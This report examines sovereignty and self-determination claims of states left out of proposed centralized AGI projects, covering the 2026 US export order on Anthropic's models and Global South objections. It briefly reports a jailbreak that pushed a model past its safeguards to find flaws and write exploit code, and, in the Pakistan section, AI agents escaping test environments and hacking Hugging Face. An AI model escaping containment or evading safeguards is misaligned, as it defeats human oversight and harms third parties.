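# Sovereignty and self-determination claims of states excluded from centralized AGI development

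## What is centralized AGI development, and which states would it leave out?

In centralized AGI development, one state or a small coalition of states builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), while all other states refrain, either by agreement or because they cannot get the means. AGI is AI that can do essentially all the economically useful cognitive work that people can do. No centralized project exists as of December 2026. Competing companies, most of them American or Chinese, build the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier models. Since 2024, a US congressional commission and several researchers have proposed giving the work to a single project. Under each proposal, most of the world's states would take no part in building AGI and would apparently have no vote.

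### Terms

People disagree about whether AGI already exists. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia declared that AGI had arrived (Revell, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. Neither man defined the term, and according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), no generally accepted test exists. Advocates of a central project tend to use demanding definitions. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), for example, the philosopher William MacAskill counts a system as AGI only if it can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise.

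Superintelligence is AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks, but governments use the word more loosely. In October 2026 the United States and 16 other countries, not including India, endorsed a declaration on "Super Intelligence" in science. IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026) suggests that they meant tools that already speed up research. A state can apparently endorse such a declaration without having any part in developing superintelligence.

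Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, and most of these proposals would ration it. According to figures in Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), GPT-4 took about 2×10²⁵ FLOP, ten thousand times as much as GPT-2 a few years earlier. The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities Risks and Safeguards*, Inside Privacy's summary of an international scientific assessment. Runs of that size need very large data centers, which other governments can see, and chips made by only a few firms, whose governments can withhold them.

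A misaligned AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. The fear is that, if capable enough, it would resist correction and nobody could stop it.

### The safety case

The argument for a single project starts with the dangers of racing. Developers who expect to lose to a rival have a reason to skimp on testing, and in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the policy researcher Miles Brundage warns that such corner-cutting could end in catastrophic accidents, misuse or violent conflict. A single developer has no rival to beat, at least within its own bloc. If it also has a comfortable lead over everyone else, it can slow down at the dangerous point when AI systems begin to speed up AI research. MacAskill thinks that even being able to pause for a few months could be hugely valuable. A single project can also use a government's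 best security to protect its model weights, the trained parameters that effectively give anyone who copies them the whole system.

It is unclear how strong the case for centralizing is. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson raise doubts about each step. They argue that China might speed up in response and reduce the western lead, that leaders who had justified the merger by the need to beat China would find it harder to pause, and that a single large project would attract more serious attempts at theft. Their very tentative best guess is that centralizing would do more harm than good because it concentrates power. They also mention a particular disadvantage for outsiders, which is that competing companies have to sell good AI widely and cheaply, while a single project would not have to. Some safety plans do not involve centralizing.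 *AI 2040* (Larsen, Dean, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) would delay superintelligence until 2040 while dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier.

### Three designs

The narrowest design includes only one state. In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up to monitor economic relations with China, made AGI its top recommendation (The Washington Times, 2024). Its *Recommendations* asks Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, with multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-center companies and top priority in defense procurement. The commission wanted to beat other states to AGI, not ask them to abstain, and the same list called for tighter controls on technology exports to China. This design would exclude the United Kingdom as much as Uganda. The original Manhattan Project is also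 a poor precedent for allies. Belfield recalls that Britain and Canada handed over research and scientists but had no part in the decisions and did not get the bomb after the war.

People still debate the idea. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues that the government should own them because AI is a weapon of mass destruction, while Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, thinks nuclear analogies are leading AI policy astray.

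Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, proposes a "US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership" of the United States, liberal democracies such as the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, France, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia, and the big AI and chip companies. Belfield considers giving member states votes, by consensus, simple majority or weighted shares as at the International Monetary Fund, but expects none of these to happen because each risks either gridlock or the United States being outvoted. The United States would make the decisions and notify or consult the other members. They could still complain, or leave and take their chips and researchers with them, which gives the Netherlands or Taiwan real leverage but Australia less. The computing clusters would be on US soil, guarded by US security agencies. China would be excluded because Belfield judges the risk of espionage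 too high.

Under Belfield's proposal, chipmakers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps only to the partnership. The proposal would not ban rival projects, but for a state that cannot make such chips, the result would be much the same as a ban.

Belfield ranks the allied project above a private project and a purely national one on legitimacy, meaning both a process that people accept as fair and a wide spread of benefits. The ranking doesn't include a global project. Belfield mentions the Global South (the loose grouping of mostly formerly colonized, poorer states in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific) in a footnote, leaving its bargaining power to further research.

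MacAskill's plan of January 2026, "Intelsat for AGI", is named after the international satellite consortium of the 1960s. Its nine founders would be the members of the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing alliance (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four countries that the chip supply chain depends on (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Other states and very large companies could buy in later. Belfield's plan includes Taiwan and excludes China, whereas MacAskill's leaves Taiwan off the list of founders to make China more likely to join, and invites both to buy equity later. Under MacAskill's plan, a state that stays out but stops training frontier models would count as "in good standing" and receive certain benefits, while one that continues training them would lose all AI-related trade.

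The nine founders together have about 760 million inhabitants, less than a tenth of humanity. None of the three designs includes India, Indonesia, Brazil or Nigeria as a founding member. MacAskill calls the membership "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population" but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to keep a single nation from deciding everything. In the notes to the newsletter version, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he adds that he has become more hesitant about whether such a project is desirable.

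*AGI and World Government* (Forethought, 2026) offers a further defense. Going from one ruler to a coalition that represents a hundred million people multiplies the number represented by a hundred million, while going from there to all eight billion multiplies it by less than a hundred. Most of the gain in moral diversity therefore comes from the first step. This is hard to fault as an argument against dictatorship, but it concerns how varied the views inside the project are, so it doesn't answer an Indonesian who objects to having no voice.

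### Counting the votes

MacAskill's plan allocates votes by equity. The United States holds 52%, the other eight founders hold 15% between them, states in good standing receive 10%, and later members can buy the remaining 23% in stages. Most decisions need a simple majority, which the United States has by itself. Major decisions need two thirds. These include the limits on the values developers may train into the AI, when to deploy a model, when to release its weights, any change to the treaty, and whether a given non-member is in good standing.

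Suppose first that all equity carries votes. The founders together have 67%, a third of a percentage point over the two-thirds threshold. Even if the rest of the world bought every share on offer and voted as one, its 33% could not block a united founding group.

Abstaining states probably hold shares without votes. The draft treaty in the plan's appendix has "vote share in proportion to equity", which on its face covers the 10% of equity for states in good standing. But the same appendix lists influence over decisions among the things members get in addition to what abstaining states get, which would be odd if abstaining states could vote too. The main proposal also limits seats on the board of governors to countries with more than 1% of the investment, and an abstaining state need not have invested anything. Companies may buy equity, but it carries no vote.

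Every share without a vote makes the voting shares weigh more:

| Equity that votes | United States | All nine founders | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 points | 52.0% | 67.0% | 33.0% |
| All but the abstaining states' 10 points | 57.8% | 74.4% | 25.6% |
| As above, with companies holding 12 of the 23 points for sale | 66.7% | 85.9% | 14.1% |
| Founders' equity only, before anyone else buys in | 77.6% | 100% | 0% |

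The United States has 52 points, which is two thirds of the vote once 22 of the 100 points carry no vote. If abstaining states do not vote, their 10 points count toward those 22, and companies need to buy only 12 more. If unsold shares carry no votes either, the United States has a two-thirds majority from the start.

MacAskill's main proposal guards against this by also requiring two thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine, to agree to a major decision, so any four can block it. The draft treaty leaves this rule out. The omission may be an oversight in what MacAskill presents as work in progress, but it matters because without the rule, share sales alone could remove the constraint on the United States. Even with the rule, only founders can block a decision this way. If the project suspected an abstaining state of a secret training run, the members would vote on that state's standing,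 almost certainly without its participation.

### Sovereignty, self-determination and four claims

Sovereignty is a state's legal independence and supreme authority over its own affairs, equal in law to that of other states. Self-determination is the right of a people to decide its political status and pursue its own development. This right belongs to peoples, including those without a state of their own, such as the Kurds. A dictator who signs away a country's AI program exercises its sovereignty, even if nearly everyone who lives there objects.

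A rule of one vote per state would follow from the legal equality of sovereign states. Forethought rejects it, partly because about a hundred small countries would each have at least a hundred times the voting power per person of the United States. That objection is fair, but it supports allocating votes by population. Forethought also worries that if votes depended on population, a country could seize power after AGI by multiplying its citizens, including digital ones. Fixing the weights at today's populations would address that, at least for a time. Allocating votes by equity stake treats neither states nor people equally, and the remaining argument for it is that the US government might agree to it.

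States can also be excluded from different things: building AGI, making decisions about it, or using it. In Belfield's partnership, Canada would help build AGI but have no right to decide anything about it. Under MacAskill's plan, an abstaining state in good standing would not help build AGI and, it seems, would have no say in decisions. It could pay for remote access to the project's models, but would never hold a copy. A state that refused to abstain would lose that access too.

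These kinds of exclusion lead to different complaints. The claim to build is the claim that a state may develop AGI itself. Saudi Arabia would make this claim if it demanded chips for a frontier training run. Belfield expects Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to resent limits on chips, and concedes that a chip agreement could be called unfair, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (NPT) has been, because the NPT lets five states keep nuclear weapons and binds the other parties not to acquire them. The claim to a say is the claim to take part in decisions that others make about AGI. Brazil could ask for a vote on when the project deploys a model without wanting to train one.

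The claim to a share is a claim to some of the benefits. Kenya might argue that an AI accident abroad would endanger Kenyans too, and that people who carry the risk should get some of the proceeds, a fairness argument that Belfield also records. The last claim, to security, is a claim not to be coerced, attacked or dominated by those who hold AGI. A state is dominated if another has the power to interfere with it at will, even if that power is never used. Pakistan would be making this claim if it asked for a guarantee that the project would never disable its nuclear deterrent. Forethought thinks that a project that went quickly from AGI to superintelligence might be able to disarm all other military powers without bloodshed and become a de facto world government, so it wants outsiders to have credible assurances that the project will not violate their sovereignty.

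Answering one of these claims does not necessarily answer the others. The safety argument for centralization weighs against the claim to build, because each new builder adds a competitor to the race. It is much weaker against Brazil's request for a vote, because a state can vote on deployment without training a model. A payment from the project's profits, however large, would not make Pakistan any harder to disarm.

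## What happened when the United States cut off foreign access to its strongest models in 2026?

In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its two strongest models. This is the nearest precedent for shutting states out of an AGI project. The order lasted 18 days and covered only the use of finished models, but it is useful evidence because it took effect in one evening and applied to America's closest allies as fully as to its rivals.

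### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both run on the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, a program that lets selected organizations use it for cyber defense. Fable 5 went on general sale with extra safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking.

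Before the order, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a state body that tests frontier models, had helped to probe Fable 5's safeguards ahead of its launch. Anthropic had also offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

On Friday, 12 June, at 5:21 pm Washington time, Anthropic received a letter from the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Until further notice, the company would need an individual license to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (Bloomberg, reprinted in News Times as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. The license requirement also covered "deemed exports", the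 legal term for releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, so a Canadian working at Anthropic's own offices lost access too.

The order applied only to foreign users, so Americans could lawfully keep using both models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

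Lutnick relied on two powers, described in the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One, from a 2018 statute, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets the department require a license when the risk of an item reaching military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia is unacceptable. Neither fits the order very well. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export, and a bill then before Congress would have given it authority over remote access. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds to require a license for every foreign person in the world. One Anthropic customer, an American company with employees in Canada, sued to have the order struck down.

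US procedure evidently did little to constrain the order. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed it and that none had to (S&P Global, 2026). Whether international law limits a state's freedom to refuse technology to others is a separate question.

### The reasons given

The letter named a risk but described no facts behind it. According to Freifeld and Shepardson, in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, officials feared that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models. Anthropic complained the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that it had received no specific details.

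The trigger seems to have been a report by Amazon researchers. They had found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting Fable 5 past its safeguards, and used it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic replied that many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the finding down. It also said that testers at the Commerce Department's AI center had judged the safeguards extraordinarily strong.

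David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, alleged that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had dismissed the warning and refused to fix the problem. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports that claim and also connects the order to fears that China had gained access to Mythos. Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* mentions two other theories, that Anthropic had angered the White House by sharing a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company, and that the order continued a feud over the Pentagon's use of Anthropic's models.

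Apart from the South Korean story, none of these explanations has much to do with America's allies. According to reports at the time, noted in City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*, Washington had not set out to target Britain or Europe and mainly wanted Anthropic to withdraw the models altogether. If that is right, the government singled out foreigners because export law was available. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, so the government had no obvious way to recall a model at home, but it could bar foreigners by letter. This is mildly reassuring about American intentions, but it means allies can apparently lose a technology because of a quarrel between a US company and its own government.

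### How the allies responded

The British government spent the following weekend lobbying for an exemption. City AM reported that a source had told the *Telegraph* there was "zero chance" of one. Officials indicated that any relaxation would probably apply worldwide. Another official told the *New York Post* that exempting any country, even a member of the G7 group of rich democracies, would be "completely illogical", according to the text reposted in Awesome Capital's *Trump officials won't let G7 access Anthropic's most advanced AI models* (2026). Both sources were anonymous, so the account of the refusal rests on press reports rather than a published decision.

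The official was partly right. A jailbreak works as well in Britain as in any other foreign country, so Fable 5 would be no safer with British users. But it also works in the United States, where the order left Fable 5 legal. Restricting users by nationality was therefore a poor way to address a flaw in the software. The restriction makes more sense as a precaution against foreign intelligence services, but then an ally could reasonably ask why it got the same treatment as China.

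British ministers concluded that the country needed more AI of its own. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, called for greater "sovereign AI capability", and the business secretary, Peter Kyle, wanted faster innovation at home. The government had already set up a £500 million Sovereign AI Fund, which The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* mentions alongside a private push worth £1 billion. The fund was less than a thousandth of Anthropic's valuation of more than $900 billion at the time. It could support useful British companies, but it was too small to make Britain a frontier developer.

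The Next Web also reports that British hospitals, financial firms and government researchers lost a tool they had built into their work. This is probably overstated, since Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days. The more serious worry was that a future cutoff would affect a model that had been in use for years. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, raised this worry at the G7 summit in Évian-les-Bains, where he compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis and warned of the "model risk" in relying on a single provider. His warning suggests a different remedy from Narayan's. A country can reduce its dependence on one provider by using several, without building a frontier model itself.

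At the same summit, governments discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to the best American models. Accounts differ on whose idea it was. The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models* reports that several member countries raised it with Lutnick at the opening dinner, whereas Granados Hernández, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, says Lutnick pitched it to them. She warns that access would become a privilege that Washington could grant or remove at will, and that allies would compete for a place on the list. The scheme might have restored Canada's access, but most countries, including Kenya, would still have been excluded.

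Existing partnerships did not protect allies from the cutoff. In the Pax Silica declaration, 24 governments agreed to cooperate on secure supply chains for AI, but the order covered "any destination worldwide" and made no exception for signatories. The researcher who describes the declaration for Brookings criticizes the administration for blindsiding allies and trading partners. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that, under the administration's own memo, no vendor should be able to cut the US government off from an important model, yet Washington made Anthropic cut off allied governments.

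### How access came back

Lutnick's second letter, sent on 26 June, removed the license requirement for Mythos 5, but only for organizations named in an annex, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he kept the right to change the list "at any time". According to Chatham House, every organization approved at this stage was American. The French government therefore could not use Mythos 5, even though a French engineer at a listed US power company could.

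The controls on both models ended on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

| From | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | On general sale worldwide | A few Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | Nobody | Listed US organizations, including their foreign staff |
| 1 July | On general sale worldwide | Listed US organizations, with talks under way on adding others, including foreign partners |

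Anthropic attributes the settlement to its work with the US government and to a new classifier that blocks the technique from the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. It also promised US agencies expanded early access to important new models, staff to help test them and significant computing power. Anthropic doesn't mention any other government helping to end the controls. An open letter against the restrictions, signed by more than 80 cybersecurity leaders, including some at Nvidia and Adobe, may have helped. But there is little sign that Britain's lobbying made a difference.

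The order did not stop any state from training its own model, so it does not bear directly on the claim to build. It bears on the claim to a share, because foreigners lost the use of existing models. In one evening, foreign users of Fable 5 lost the same kind of remote access that MacAskill's plan offers to abstaining states.

An abstaining state could be worse off than Britain was in June. British firms could switch to Anthropic's older models, to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or to Kimi K2.7, a freely available Chinese model. If Anthropic was right that the jailbreak added little, they could use those models for most of the same security work. A single AGI project might leave no comparable substitute, although open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep, might partly fill the gap. But an abstaining state under MacAskill's plan would have a treaty. If the United States kept to it, the state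 would have more protection than anyone had against Lutnick's letter.

The restoration of access matters less for the claim to security, because Washington could still cut foreign users off at will after 1 July. Froman compares the American position to control of a chokepoint that Washington can open or close. The United States has a practical reason for restraint, since it wants the world to build on American technology and each cutoff gives customers a reason to look elsewhere. But that restraint depends on Washington's view of its own interests, and it would presumably weaken if customers could not replace the model.

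### The framework since July

The June cutoff overlapped with a broader system that was already taking shape. On 2 June, Trump had signed an executive order that told officials to draft a framework giving the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release. By its express terms, the order does not create any mandatory license (HSF Kramer, 2026). Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to limit a model before its launch.

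The administration completed the framework in August and kept it secret. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that it relies on voluntary cooperation and does not restrict open models after release. The Center for American Progress calls the result "de facto licensing", because companies had just seen what could happen to Anthropic. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* offers some support for that reading, citing two people familiar with the matter who told CNBC that the government now decided which organizations could join Anthropic's and OpenAI's early-access programs. The White House maintains that participation is voluntary.

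Foreign governments cannot look up what the framework means for them. In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) still listed whether it prevents companies from sharing models with other governments as an open question. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes an exclusive US preview of models above a classified threshold, before any other "trusted partner" gets access. If so, even trusted allies must wait, and they cannot know which models are affected.

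In early September, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to Britain's AISI, which raised fears in the UK that Washington alone would review frontier AI (Ruberry, 2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*). Later that month, the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold Claude Opus 5.5 and two GPT-6 models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official explained that "they're American companies" and said that this had been the policy for every new frontier model (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI*, citing *Politico*). AISI helped to test Fable 5 before its June launch, so if the policy bars British testing before launch, it must be fairly recent. It may only require AISI to wait until US authorities have finished their tests.

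This loss differs from the one in June. The companies launched the new models on 22 September, so British customers could presumably use them. But the British government risked losing the chance to examine a model before its citizens began relying on it, and to raise objections while the developer could still act on them. This affects both the claim to a say and the claim to security, since a state that cannot test a model has to trust another government's account of what it can do.

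The British government's latest statement is more upbeat. In a written answer of 3 December, published in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), the Foreign Office minister Chris Elmore wrote that AISI "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment". He did not specify whether AISI tests all of them, or whether the Americans go first. Elmore was answering an MP who had asked whether Britain had discussed with Washington a proposal to let the US government halt advanced AI development on safety grounds. He replied that the two countries talk regularly about AI and that the prime minister wants an international agreement on four "guardrails", but did not confirm that they had discussed the proposal.

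## What do governments and movements in the Global South object to?

Britain and Canada complained in 2026 about losing access to American models. Governments and activists in the Global South have wider complaints. They say their countries depend on AI built elsewhere, have little part in writing the rules, and supply data, labor and minerals for too little in return. Some also suspect that safety will become an excuse for holding their countries back. Nearly all of these complaints are about today's AI industry, so it isn't obvious which would apply to a centralized AGI project.

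The fullest record of these objections comes from the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It was the first forum with a General Assembly mandate in which all states could discuss AI governance, according to *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law. The post reports more than 4,200 attendees from nearly 170 states, while the co-chairs' summary reports more than 3,000 people and 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The United Nations set up the Dialogue for discussion and sharing lessons, so the speeches are evidence of what governments want but commit nobody to much.

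### Dependence on foreign AI

In Geneva, the South Centre, a policy research organization that developing countries run jointly, warned that most developing countries cannot build, govern or benefit from AI. In its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), it said they risk a lasting dependence on foreign systems, including some trained on their own data. It asked for mandatory technology transfer, money for computing infrastructure, and open-source AI that a country can adapt to its own languages without tying itself to one supplier. It also argued that access to AI without the capability to use it is not inclusion. By that standard, the remote access that MacAskill's plan offers to abstaining states would have to come with training and infrastructure, but not necessarily with permission to build.

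The Group of 77 is a UN bloc of more than 130 developing countries that usually speaks jointly with China. Its *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), which Uruguay's delegation read out in Geneva, predicted that the next divide would be over the capacity to shape AI: "to develop it, govern it, adapt it to national contexts". The foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, made a similar point to the UN Security Council in September. She said developing countries "cannot be reduced to the role of mere users", according to *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Dunya News.

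India came closest to claiming a right to build advanced AI. Its external affairs minister, S. Jaishankar, told the General Assembly that India believes in "the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem" by developing its own models, as Jahangir and Hendrix report in *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (2026). He did not say how capable those models should be. The national program that the Permanent Mission of India to the UN describes is fairly modest: more chips, nearly 300 open-source models on a public platform, over 2,000 datasets, and training for about 10 million people a year. A treaty that capped the largest training runs would affect almost none of this. India could still object to the cap in principle, and might well want to train larger models later.

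The sums under discussion are also far too small for a frontier program. In New Delhi in February 2026, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, proposed a Global Fund on AI to pay for skills, data and affordable computing in developing countries. The UN's target for the fund is $3 billion, which would be less than $25 million for each G77 member if shared equally.

Two networks of civil society groups, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, doubt that open-source models are enough. In a joint statement quoted in *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* (Lean, 2026), they point out that such models often run on infrastructure that a few corporations own. They want a public computing facility, with research centers around the world that researchers from developing countries could use. Their point is relevant to the June cutoff because a ministry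 that runs a downloaded model on rented American servers could presumably still lose access to it if Washington interfered with the servers.

### A part in the rules

The demand for a say in how AI is governed has the broadest support. Barbados' prime minister, Mia Mottley, told the General Assembly that AI will affect every state and therefore needs "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, asked for an African stake in the rules, and Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, wanted a UN convention on AI. In Geneva, the G77 argued that governance would fail if only the most technologically capable countries shaped it, and called the UN the most legitimate forum.

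The South Centre asked more specifically that developing countries help set safety approaches and evaluation frameworks. This matters for AGI because whoever designs the evaluations largely decides when a model counts as safe to release.

Mottley's argument needs some support, because many decisions affect every state even though only some states take part in them. When the US Federal Reserve raises interest rates, borrowing becomes more expensive in Ghana, but few people think Ghana should have a seat on its board. The best reason for treating AI differently is probably the size of the possible harm. That reason is weak for an ordinary chatbot and much stronger for a system that might escape human control. Mottley also asked for less than a veto, since a state can have an opportunity to shape a rule and still lose the vote.

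The United States rejects even the direction of these proposals. At the Security Council in September, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Each of the main designs for a centralized project gives the United States the leading role, so a UN forum could hardly bind the project without American consent. Some states also struggle to attend such a forum at all, and during the preparations for Geneva the G77 asked for travel support so that developing countries could send representatives.

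### Data, labor and minerals

In September 2025, Somalia's president, Hassan Sheikh Mohamud, warned the Security Council of "digital colonialism", according to BABL AI's *U.N. Security Council Weighs AI's Promise and Peril in High-Level Debate*. Two civil society networks, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, develop the charge in their *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026). They argue that communities in the South supply badly paid labor for training models, along with minerals, land, energy and water, but have no power to shape the result or benefit from it. They also say that a few American and Chinese companies control over 90% of the world's AI data center capacity.

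The networks compare this trade to colonial trade, in which raw materials left a territory cheaply and finished goods came back at a price the buyer could not influence. The comparison is inexact, because no foreign power governs Somalia and the governments of mineral-exporting countries license the mines themselves. But the networks' complaint is about who sets the terms of the trade, and a country can have very little influence over those terms without being a colony.

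As a remedy, the networks want to borrow the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities" from climate agreements, under which all states have duties but richer states have heavier ones. Applied to AI, this would mean global support for infrastructure and models that people in the South lead. The networks also want states to adopt a binding UN treaty on human rights abuses by corporations and to make sure it covers AI supply chains.

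Governments mainly ask for better terms for the data and minerals they supply. The South Centre proposes classifying training data as a "sovereign resource", so that developing countries could control its extraction and share in the gains. Congo's prime minister, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, linked AI infrastructure to her country's cobalt and backed a fund for building AI capacity, while Lamola wanted Africa to process more of its minerals at home, according to Jahangir and Hendrix.

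Congo's claim is fairly easy to understand, since the country sells cobalt and wants more for it. But most cobalt goes into batteries, so Congo probably has less leverage over an AGI project than the Netherlands or Taiwan. A country with no minerals to sell cannot make the same argument.

The argument from data applies to nearly every country but is much harder to turn into a sum of money. A model learns from an enormous mixture of text and images, and nobody can readily say how much of its value comes from, for example, Kenyan web pages. Developers also already have copies of much of this material, so a new rule would mostly affect data they collect later.

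Governments also make a more general claim to a share of AI's benefits, which doesn't depend on having supplied anything. At India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026, the participants declared that AI's promise is "best realized only when its benefits are shared by humanity" (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026). According to Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026), 86 countries and two international organizations endorsed the declaration. That sentence about sharing benefits is easy to endorse because it doesn't specify how large the share should be or who owes it. South Korea, which would be a founder of MacAskill's project, has since proposed a Global AI Hub so that no country misses out on AI's basic benefits.

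### Safety as a reason to hold others back

Pakistan's objection applies most directly to a centralized project. Its foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, raised it on 23 September at the Security Council's first meeting specifically about the dangers of increasingly capable AI, including the loss of human control. The Center on International Cooperation recounts that the UN's scientific panel had just described a real case, in which AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their test environments in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

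Dar took the calls to slow frontier AI seriously but insisted that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". He argued that a safety agenda could turn into a strategy of technological exclusion if a few countries set the pace while restrictions held the others back. Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026) also quotes him saying that decisions about the risks "cannot rest with a handful of companies or capitals".

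This is a fair description of MacAskill's plan, in which only members could keep training frontier models without losing AI-related trade. But Dar also said that humans must keep control over the speed and nature of AI's future capabilities, so he was not defending a right to build whatever a state likes. He wanted the decisions made in UN forums open to every state. A pause that bound the United States and China as tightly as Pakistan would therefore seem to satisfy him, provided that Pakistan had helped negotiate it.

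Pakistan is also worried about its security. In September 2025 its defense minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, told the Security Council that AI must not become "a tool of coercion, or technological monopoly", according to Dawn's *Pakistan calls for AI to be regulated under UN charter*. The government has long experience of a similar dispute over nuclear weapons, which it built without joining the NPT.

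Nigeria's objection is different and, I would say, weaker as an answer to the safety case.

Vice President Kashim Shettima, delivering President Bola Tinubu's statement to the General Assembly, said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." He accepted that people could use AI to wage war, but weighed this against its value for health, farming and education. If AGI is as dangerous as advocates of a single project fear, their fear is not paranoia and this reply fails. Dar's objection would still hold, because he accepts the danger and asks who should manage it.

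Some safety measures are less open to the charge of gatekeeping. On 21 September, Finland and Norway launched a call for testing frontier models before deployment, with independent evaluation and common standards. Jahangir and Hendrix report that 22 leaders supported it at launch. Such tests would apply first to the companies that already have frontier models. They could still burden a newcomer with fewer staff, but they would not prohibit it from developing a frontier model.

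### China's definition of digital sovereignty

In Geneva, China's ambassador, Jia Guide, defined digital sovereignty as the right of countries to choose AI products independently, without being coerced into taking sides. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported the definition in *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026). Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN in New York, repeated the idea at the Security Council in September and criticized exclusive "small circles" in technology, according to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026).

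Sovereignty in this sense is a buyer's freedom to choose between sellers, so a state that imports all its AI can still be fully sovereign. It doesn't include a right to build AI or to vote on how others build it, although Fu separately called for developing countries to have more representation and a stronger voice.

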